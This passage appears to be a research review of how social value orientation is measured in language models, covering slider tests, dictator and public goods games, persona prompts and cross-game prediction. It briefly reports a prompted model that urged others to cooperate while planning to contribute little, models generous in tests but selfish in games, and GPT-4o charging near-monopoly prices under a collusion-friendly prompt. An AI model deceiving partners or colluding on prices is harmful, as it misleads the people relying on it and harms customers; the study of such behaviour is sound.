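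| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 43% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

The profiles clearly had a systematic effect on the models' choices. A higher score made stopping less likely at every step of both games except the last step of the game that ends with nothing. This exception shows that the models weren't simply associating "prosocial" with "pass", because passing at that step leaves both players with nothing, which gives a prosocial player even more reason to stop.

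But the models didn't treat the angle as a fixed weight either. A player who expects the partner to stop at the next step should stop at each of the first five steps if θ is 7.8°, and pass at each if θ is 37.5°. The models stopped only 28% of the time at the first step with a profile at 7.8°, and 76% of the time at the fifth step of the game that ends with nothing with a profile at 37.5°. The comparison is rough because a slider score isn't exactly a θ, but the differences are large.

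### Obeying an orientation and having one

A model that plays differently under each profile has learned something about how people with different orientations behave, but this doesn't show how the model behaves without a profile. Saponara and colleagues draw a similar distinction and argue that SVO profiles can help simulate people even if the model has no stable preferences of its own.

The distinction matters less in practice if an agent always runs with the same prompt. The measured orientation then belongs to the model and the prompt together, much as Baker's agents received their orientation as an input. But anyone who edits the prompt has to measure the orientation again.

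*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) uses Google's gemini-1.5-flash-002 to run five players in Port of Mars, a game set in a Martian settlement. Players divide their time between maintaining shared infrastructure and collecting points for themselves, and everyone loses if the infrastructure fails. The prompt explains the SVO measure and gives each player an angle. The five angles are −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°.

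The player at −15° put about 3 blocks of time per round into the infrastructure and finished with 10 points on average, while the player at 60° put in 7 and finished with 4. The player at −15° took 60% of its chances to score points by damaging the infrastructure, and the player at 60° took 20%, although the rate didn't fall steadily across the angles in between. The settlement survived in 81% of games, more often than in recent games with people. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that the model may have a prosocial tendency that the prompts don't fully override. They also point out that their players always met before each round, and that survival fell to 71% without the meetings.

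They had no human data on SVO in this game, so they checked the method with four cultural outlooks that an earlier study had measured in people. The prompted groups ranked in the same order as the human groups for how often they damaged the infrastructure. The human groups did not differ significantly in how much they invested, but the prompted groups' averages ranged from 13 to 34 blocks. The model may therefore exaggerate the trait the prompt describes.

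A model's writing can also be a poor guide to how it plays. When the −15° player was the leader, it urged the others to put the settlement first while planning to contribute as little as possible. This is a problem for *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), which sorts 360 samples of models' written reasoning into SVO categories. Workers and peasants reasoned more prosocially than bosses and kings in the same game. However, weaker players have more to gain from keeping cooperation going, as the study notes, and Agent B cooperated for the same kind of reason.

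An angle in a prompt can also be ambiguous. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) assigns the leader of a simulated fishing community a category and a random angle within it. The range for altruists starts at 57.15°, a slider cut-off, and ends at 90°, a value of θ that would score only 61.39° on the slider. The prompt also describes individualists as concerned only with their own outcomes, but allows them angles up to 22.45°. As a θ, 22° gives the other's outcome 40% of the weight of one's own, so a leader with that angle can't follow both the number and the description. Researchers could test which one a model follows by giving it the slider after the prompt.

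### Equal splits, and models that reason

Many studies use the Dictator Game instead of the slider. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, running each of ten wordings of the instructions ten times. Most models usually gave away half, whereas people give about 28% on average. Claude and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to half in all conditions. Gemini's answers varied with small changes in wording, and it gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". Adding DeepSeek's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) before the game made several models more generous, including some from other companies.

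Cook, Modig and colleagues (2025) also found mostly equal splits in games of this kind. They estimated the parameters of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function and found that the models were more averse to inequality than people typically are, but prompts that hid the social context could change this aversion.

An equal split doesn't give an angle, even if the model chooses it every time, because an agent with a fixed θ would keep everything or give everything away. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a more informative version, in which the other player receives only a quarter of what the model gives up. With $100 to divide, a model that wanted equal payoffs would give up $80, leaving each player with $20, while one that wanted the largest total would give up nothing.

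The eight models in the slider study ran without reasoning, because the method only works if the first token is the answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps first, but researchers can ask them the same item repeatedly and count the answers. A hundred answers would give each option's share to within about 10 percentage points.

Results with reasoning may well differ. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models without explicit reasoning, such as GPT-4o, with reasoning models, such as o1, in six games and found that the reasoning models consistently cooperated less. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a model might defect more only because its reasoning shows that defecting earns more points, even if it gives its partner's points as much weight as before. The Dictator Game, also among the six, is better evidence of that weight because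 it involves no strategy.

Models' answers can still depend on context when they reason first. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models divided sums of $5 to $15 in a Dictator Game, in some cases after the researchers had induced sadness. Models in thinking mode gave more after sadness was induced, matching the human pattern, while the effect was weaker and less consistent in the other models.

### A battery of propensities

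Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, define 28 tendencies for AI systems, each on a scale from −3 to +3. They distinguish cooperativeness from "unilateral charity (Social Value Orientation)", but none of the 28 scales is called SVO, and the closest is altruism. "Unilateral charity" is too narrow a description of SVO, which also covers people who want the largest total for both parties. The source they cite for cooperativeness is itself a paper on SVO. They also measure cooperativeness and competitiveness on separate scales, so an agent can be high on both. On the SVO circle the two are 90° apart, so no single angle is close to both.

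Each of these items states a goal, unlike slider items. In one example from the description of cooperativeness, the goal is to maximise a personal sales bonus, and the agent can either keep a promising lead or share it with a colleague. If it shares the lead, both miss their targets. Stating a goal could help separate preference from obedience, because an agent that understands the item and still shares the lead isn't just following its instructions.

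The validation so far covers only the items. GPT-4o wrote all 8,376 of them, each with an intended range of levels at which an agent should choose the correct option. GPT-5.1 then judged the range for each item without seeing the intended one. The two ranges matched exactly for 30.5% of items and were within one level at both ends for 83.2%. For cooperativeness, the figures were 62.1% and 97.1%. This agreement shows that two language models interpret the descriptions in much the same way. Romero and colleagues say explicitly that it isn't an estimate of any AI system's propensity, so nobody yet knows whether the scores would predict behaviour.

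### People are inconsistent too

A defender of these tests can reply that people's answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that, for most of the definitions of fairness it studied, both people and language models were less likely to call an allocation fair when asked to compare shares than when asked whether a share met some threshold. People's slider scores also change when they retake the test. In Frei and colleagues' panel, the one-week correlation of 0.79 and standard deviation of 14° imply that a person's score typically changed by about 9°.

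The reply is reasonable, but an unstable score is a bigger problem when the subjects' scores are close together. The eight models' means were all within 29° of each other, so a shift of 9° could easily change their ranking.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to give people and a large number of models the same items in both orders and with both prompts, and run the models with and without reasoning. They could then correlate scores across versions, separately for people and for models. If the correlations were similar, order and framing effects would be no stronger an objection to testing models than to testing people. If the correlation were much lower for models, their slider scores would depend too much on presentation to be used for ranking the models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), which examines when models' self-reports predict their behaviour, separates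 tests within one session from tests across sessions. The same precaution applies here, because a model that can see its earlier answers may repeat them.

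## Do preferences estimated in one setting predict a language model's play in another?

A language model can answer tests of orientation consistently and still play games as if it had a different orientation. Abels and colleagues looked for this mismatch in three models: Gemma 4 31B (Google), Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) and Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba). They estimated each model's preferences from 15 tests and, separately, from each of three games, then examined how well the estimates from one setting predicted choices in another.

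### Three dilemmas and 15 tests

In each game, the model plays one to five rounds with a scripted partner. Both players get 10 tokens per round, and each chooses a number from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the partner's rule, such as always choosing 5 or copying the model's last choice, so the model doesn't have to guess what its partner will do. This removes one of the main obstacles to inferring preferences from play.

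In the public goods game, the number is a contribution. Each contributed token returns part of a token to the contributor and part to the partner, and the two parts total more than 1. If these parts are 0.6 and 0.7, the model loses 0.4 for each token it contributes and its partner gains 0.7, so in a single round an agent with a fixed θ should contribute if θ is above 29.7°. The returns vary between scenarios, and in some of them one player gets twice as many tokens as the other for the same earnings. Across all scenarios, the threshold ranges from 0.7° to 61.1°, so the game can distinguish many angles that would get the same slider score.

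In the collective-risk dilemma, two players contribute tokens to prevent a loss. If their total is below a target of 5, 10 or 15 tokens, both may lose some or all of what they kept. With a 50% risk of losing everything, even a selfish player does better on average by covering a shortfall of 4 tokens, but not by covering one of 6.

In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number a player chooses is their effort in harvesting a shared stock, which can collapse. More total effort lowers the return on each unit of effort for both players. In one version, a player earns 10 + 0.2 × own effort × (18 − total effort) per round. If the partner's effort is 6, a selfish player considering only that round chooses 6, while a player maximising the pair's combined earnings chooses 3.

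Each game also has an environmental outcome, which the prompt lists in separate units and never adds to anyone's earnings. Abels and colleagues created 500 scenarios for each game. Each model played 100 of them ten times and the rest once.

The 15 tests include the slider, 39 choices between two allocations, 50 budgets with different prices of giving, and several tests that trade off the model's own tokens against an environmental cause. The tests have 220 choices in all, so the results don't depend on the slider's coarse scoring.

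The models took the tests and played the games under 24 persona prompts and, as a control, without a persona. The prompts describe in words how much the model should care about its own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs and the environment. Some personas favor a smaller gap and some a larger one. One persona cares about none of these things, so the estimates can be compared with a target for the other 23.

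### What a model wants and how it chooses

The analysis assumes that a model values an outcome at

U = (1/10) · ( m · [(1 − a) · own + a · other] − q · |own − other| + g · E )

where E is the environmental outcome, m is the weight on material payoffs, a is the partner's share of that weight, q is the dislike of inequality and g is the weight on the environment. The weights m, |q| and g add up to 1. If q and g are zero, U is the weighted sum that defines the SVO angle, with tan θ = a/(1 − a), so a = 0.5 corresponds to 45°.

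Since *a* can't be negative, the formula can't describe a competitor, who wants the partner to have less regardless of who is ahead. A negative *q* rewards a large gap, but a player who is behind would also benefit when the partner gets further ahead.

Five more parameters describe how the model turns these values into choices:

- The discount factor δ multiplies the value of later rounds, so at δ = 0 only the present round counts.
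- The one-step share ω is the probability that the model looks only at the present round when it makes a decision.
- The precision γ sets how reliably the model picks the action it values more, as in Charness and Rabin's choice rule.
- The repetition bias b makes the previous action more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.
- The lapse rate ε is the probability that the model picks an action at random.

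How far ahead a player plans can affect the θ inferred from its choices. Suppose a player can take extra tokens from a shared stock, which gives it 4 tokens now but makes both players lose 3 each in the next round. A selfish player who plans ahead takes the tokens because it still gains 1 overall. A player who plans ahead and gives both payoffs equal weight leaves them, because the two players together would lose 2. But if the equal-weight player considers only the present round, it sees a gain of 4 and no loss to anyone, so it takes the tokens too. An observer who assumes that everyone plans ahead would then infer a θ below 18.4° for this player, although its true θ is 45°.

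The table gives the chance that different players take the tokens. Precision is 20 unless stated otherwise.

| Player | Takes the tokens |
|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | 88% |
| Equal weight, plans ahead | 12% |
| Equal weight, looks only at the present round | 98% |
| Equal weight, looks only at the present round half the time (ω = 0.5) | 55% |
| Equal weight, counts the next round half as much (δ = 0.5) | 73% |
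| Equal weight, precision of 5 | 38% |
| Equal weight, took tokens last time (b = 3) | 73% |
| Equal weight, lapses 40% of the time | 27% |

An experimenter can tell selfishness from short-sightedness by changing when the cost arrives. If both players lost the 3 tokens immediately, a short-sighted player would leave the extra tokens and a selfish one would still take them. Varying the number of rounds does something similar, since a one-round game has no later rounds to overlook.

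Abels and colleagues estimate preferences and behavioural parameters together by finding the combinations that make the recorded choices most probable. Their starting assumptions favour planning ahead and precise choice, so if a selfish planner and a short-sighted altruist explain the data equally well, the method leans towards the selfish planner. They acknowledge that joint estimation isn't guaranteed to separate preferences from behavioural parameters uniquely.

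### Generous in tests, selfish in games

Without a persona, all three models divided the material weight about equally between themselves and the other person in the tests (θ of about 45°). In all three games, the partner's share was close to zero (θ of about 0°). The models also gave the environment much more weight in the tests than in the games. The inequality weight was near zero in both.

Failure to plan ahead can't explain the difference, which also appears in the final round of each game, when there are no later rounds to consider. Abels and colleagues predicted final-round choices from the parameters fitted to the tests. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where the predicted payoffs were fairly balanced but the models kept most of the tokens.

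Partners did better in the other two games, but this doesn't contradict an estimate near 0°. A selfish player may contribute to avoid a loss that would also hit its partner, or limit its harvesting because crowding reduces its own return.

The cause of the gap is unclear. In the tests, the other person is a passive recipient, whereas in the games the partner earns its own tokens and follows a rule stated in the prompt. The models may treat such a partner as an opponent, or as a program with no interests. They may also have learned that dividing money with a stranger is a test of generosity, while a game is something to win. Changing the description of the partner without changing the payoffs would help separate these explanations.

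The estimated weight on the partner's payoff was similar across the three games. This is the study's best evidence that an unprompted model's orientation carries over between games, although it comes from three models that all look selfish. The environmental weight carried over less well, and was higher in the collective-risk dilemma than in the common-pool dilemma for every model.

### What the personas change

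With personas, the estimated weights broadly followed the instructions. Across all the weights, the correlation between target and estimate was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the tests. In the games, personas meant to ignore the partner's payoff gave it an average share of 0.05, and those meant to care only about the partner's payoff gave it 0.93. If inequality and the environment had no weight, these shares would correspond to social value orientation angles of about 3° and 86°.

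The models were worse at finer distinctions. Personas with a target of one third for the material weight m averaged 0.47 in the games, and those with a target of one half averaged 0.48. When many of the targets are extreme, a model can achieve a high correlation just by distinguishing "not at all" from "completely". Weights also varied between games. Personas told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but only 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

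The tests predicted how models weighed the partner's payoff much better with personas than without. Abels and colleagues correlated each game's estimates with the targets, the test results and the estimates from the other games. For Gemma and Qwen, all three correlated strongly with the estimates for the partner's payoff in each game. Estimates from other games were clearly better predictors than the tests only for the environmental and material weights. So when personas differ in how much they care about others, a test can roughly rank them by how much they will favor their partner in a game. The tests failed to predict how selfishly the same models would play without a persona.

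Persona results are weak evidence about unprompted models. A prompt that tells a model to care only about other people affects both its test answers and its play, so the two will agree if the model follows instructions. Without a persona prompt, the tests and the games disagreed by about 45°. Even for a model that always runs with the same persona, the results may depend on the wording, because each persona and each game was worded in only one way.

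Personas also work better on some models than others. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o in its system prompt that it was purely self-interested, but it still cooperated at a high rate in their games.

### From one game to another

Abels and colleagues first tested prediction within each game. They fitted the full model to three-quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest, keeping all repetitions of a scenario in the same set. The full model predicted choices better than a version that kept the persona's intended preferences and fitted only the behavioural parameters, and better than one that fitted preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice.

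The test of transfer between games applies all the parameters fitted in one game to another, without refitting. The baseline is a perfect planner with the preferences described in the persona prompt. The table summarises the results for each pair of games. Calibration is how well the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, and the outcome profile is the predicted mix of payoffs, inequality and environmental effects.

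| Fitted in | Tested in | Most likely choice | Calibration | Outcome profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collective risk | better for all three models | better | mixed |
| Public goods | Common pool | worse for Qwen | better | mixed |
| Collective risk | Public goods | no model worse | better | better for all three |
| Collective risk | Common pool | worse for Qwen | better | better for all three |
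| Common pool | Public goods | worse for Muse | worse | worse for all three |
| Common pool | Collective risk | better for all three models | better | mixed |

In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and pair, the transferred parameters predicted the model's choice at least as well as its own instructions did, and they did only modestly worse in the other three. The collective-risk dilemma was the most informative source for every model. It combines the costly contributions of the public goods game with the common-pool dilemma's aim of preventing a shared loss. Parameters from the common-pool dilemma predicted play in the public goods game poorly, perhaps because selfish and considerate players both have reasons to hold back in the former.

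The size of the advantage depends heavily on the measure. One measure scores each prediction by the probability it gave to the action the model chose. The perfect planner has a precision of 10,000, so if it puts weight only on its own payoff and one action earns it one token less than another, it gives the worse action a probability of about e^(−1000). If the model chooses that action even once, the planner scores very badly. Abels and colleagues say that the advantage on this measure mainly reflects the planner's near-certainty. Comparing only the action that each prediction rates most likely is fairer, because adding noise to the planner usually wouldn't change which action that is.

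Even so, the comparison can't show whether the preferences or the behavioural parameters carry over, because it always transfers both together. A model that tends to repeat its last choice may do so in every game, and transferring that repetition bias would then improve the predictions even if the transferred preferences were useless. Researchers could separate the two by transferring only the preferences, or by combining one persona's behavioural parameters with another persona's preferences. If swapping the preferences made the predictions much worse, the preferences would be contributing to their accuracy. Researchers could also compare the predictions with those from simple rules, such as always contributing nothing, which would predict a selfish persona's play in the public goods game quite well.

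The two transfer results in the abstract also come from different conditions. The successful transfer between games is an average over the 23 personas, while the failed prediction of final-round outcomes from tests comes from models without a persona. A fair comparison of how well tests and games predict play would need to use both in the same condition and score their predictions on the same choices.

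### Different payoffs, same rules

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o six sets of payoffs in each of three games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first. They fitted one utility function to all three games, so they didn't test whether preferences estimated in one game predict play in another. We can do a simple version of that test with their data.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the highest threshold, 52.1°, GPT-4o returned cooperation 90% of the time. If a fixed weight explains this, GPT-4o's θ as second player is above 52.1°. In the Trust Game, the second player either shares the proceeds of an investment, which gives both players R, or keeps them, which gives the second player T and the investor S. The threshold for sharing therefore has the same formula as the threshold for returning cooperation. The table shows how often people and GPT-4o shared.

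| T, R, P, S | Threshold | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 50, 30, 10 | 45.0° | 18% | 88% |
| 80, 50, 30, 20 | 45.0° | 27% | 86% |
| 90, 60, 30, 10 | 31.0° | 25% | 98% |
| 80, 60, 30, 20 | 26.6° | 35% | 100% |
| 90, 70, 30, 10 | 18.4° | 40% | 98% |
| 80, 70, 30, 20 | 11.3° | 51% | 100% |

A player with a θ above 52.1° would share in all six variants, and GPT-4o nearly always did. A habit of choosing equal payoffs would predict the same thing, but the small differences between variants are better explained by a weight on the other player's payoff. Over both games, GPT-4o returned cooperation or shared 88% of the time when the threshold was 45° or higher, and 99% when it was lower. A slightly noisy player with a θ not far above the highest thresholds would behave this way, which fits the angle of about 57° that Lu and colleagues' estimates imply when the model is ahead.

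The same angle, inferred from choices where GPT-4o could end up ahead, doesn't predict its play in the Ultimatum Game when accepting would leave it behind. GPT-4o often rejected the lowest offer, which no positive θ can explain because accepting gives both players more than rejecting.

GPT-4o's behaviour as an investor is even weaker evidence of its orientation. It invested at least 94% of the time, while people invested between 18% and 62% of the time. But it also expected at least 60% of partners to share, while people expected between 19% and 42% to share. A selfish player with GPT-4o's expectations would expect to earn more by investing in every variant.

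Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly cooperated in the same games, except in accepting offers in the Ultimatum Game. As second players, they behaved in all three games as a θ of about 0° predicts. A stable orientation across games may therefore be easiest to find in models that maximise only their own points.

### Larger and smaller stakes

GPT-4o's results in these games were the same whether Lu and colleagues told it that a point was worth 50 cents, $50 or $5,000. Scaling the payoffs themselves had more effect in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, where GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. The prompts were in English or Vietnamese and gave each player a cooperative or selfish personality.

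GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were small, and Mistral Large defected more when they were large. Noisy choices would produce both effects without a change in either model's orientation if GPT-4o prefers to cooperate and Mistral Large prefers to defect.

Noise is a less convincing explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's play, since it mostly defected when the payoffs were smallest and mostly cooperated when they were larger. In a single round, noise can move the cooperation rate toward 50% but not past it, although in a repeated game one accidental defection may set off others. The study suggests that Claude misread the small numbers in the Vietnamese prompts and tried to maximize its penalties.

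There is also some doubt about what the models saw. The study's labels for cooperation and defection make sense only if the numbers in the matrix are penalties, but the text calls them payoffs. The matrix printed for the smallest stakes also has two entries swapped, which makes one option better for both players whatever happens, so there is no dilemma. This is probably a misprint, but if the models saw the same matrix, their choices at the smallest stakes can't be compared with the rest.

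*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* uses a similar game with ten multipliers spanning five orders of magnitude, and treats the entries as penalties throughout. In a check of the game records, players did better when their partner cooperated (a rank correlation of 0.92), while their own cooperation had almost no correlation with their results (−0.02). This confirms that the actions were labeled as intended but, according to the paper, doesn't show that the models understood the dilemma.

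Changing the relative payoffs gives a clearer prediction than scaling them. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* includes a three-player public goods game in which contributions are multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and shared equally. An agent that weighs its own payoff against the mean of the other two should contribute if its social value orientation angle is above 59.9°, 26.6° or 2.0° respectively. All three models contributed more as the factor rose, as a population of agents with fixed but different angles would. However, the prompt told every player to maximise its personal payoff, so the contributions reflect how closely the models followed that goal, or how much they expected to gain from later cooperation, as well as any concern for the other players.

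### From games to prices

Lu and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o in a pricing game quite unlike the training games, in which two firms repeatedly set prices. With a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged nearly as much as a monopolist would. The selfish version charged less, and the moral version charged the least, though still more than the competitive price. With a prompt that emphasised competition, the original GPT-4o charged slightly more than the competitive price, the selfish version matched it, and the moral version charged clearly less.

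The original model was the most cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the least competitive in the market. This could be called a consistent concern for the other player only if we ignore the customers, who pay more when the firms cooperate. An SVO angle describes how an agent treats one particular other party, so researchers using it in a market have to decide whether that party is the rival or the customer.

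The moral version's prices are harder to reconcile with its training. Two firms that charge the same price earn most at the monopoly price. If earnings mean the firm's profits, a concern for what would happen if both firms followed the same strategy should therefore push prices above the competitive level. But the moral version priced below that level when the prompt emphasised competition. It may have carried over from the training games a general idea of moral behaviour, which in a market can mean low prices, rather than the utility function that produced the training examples.
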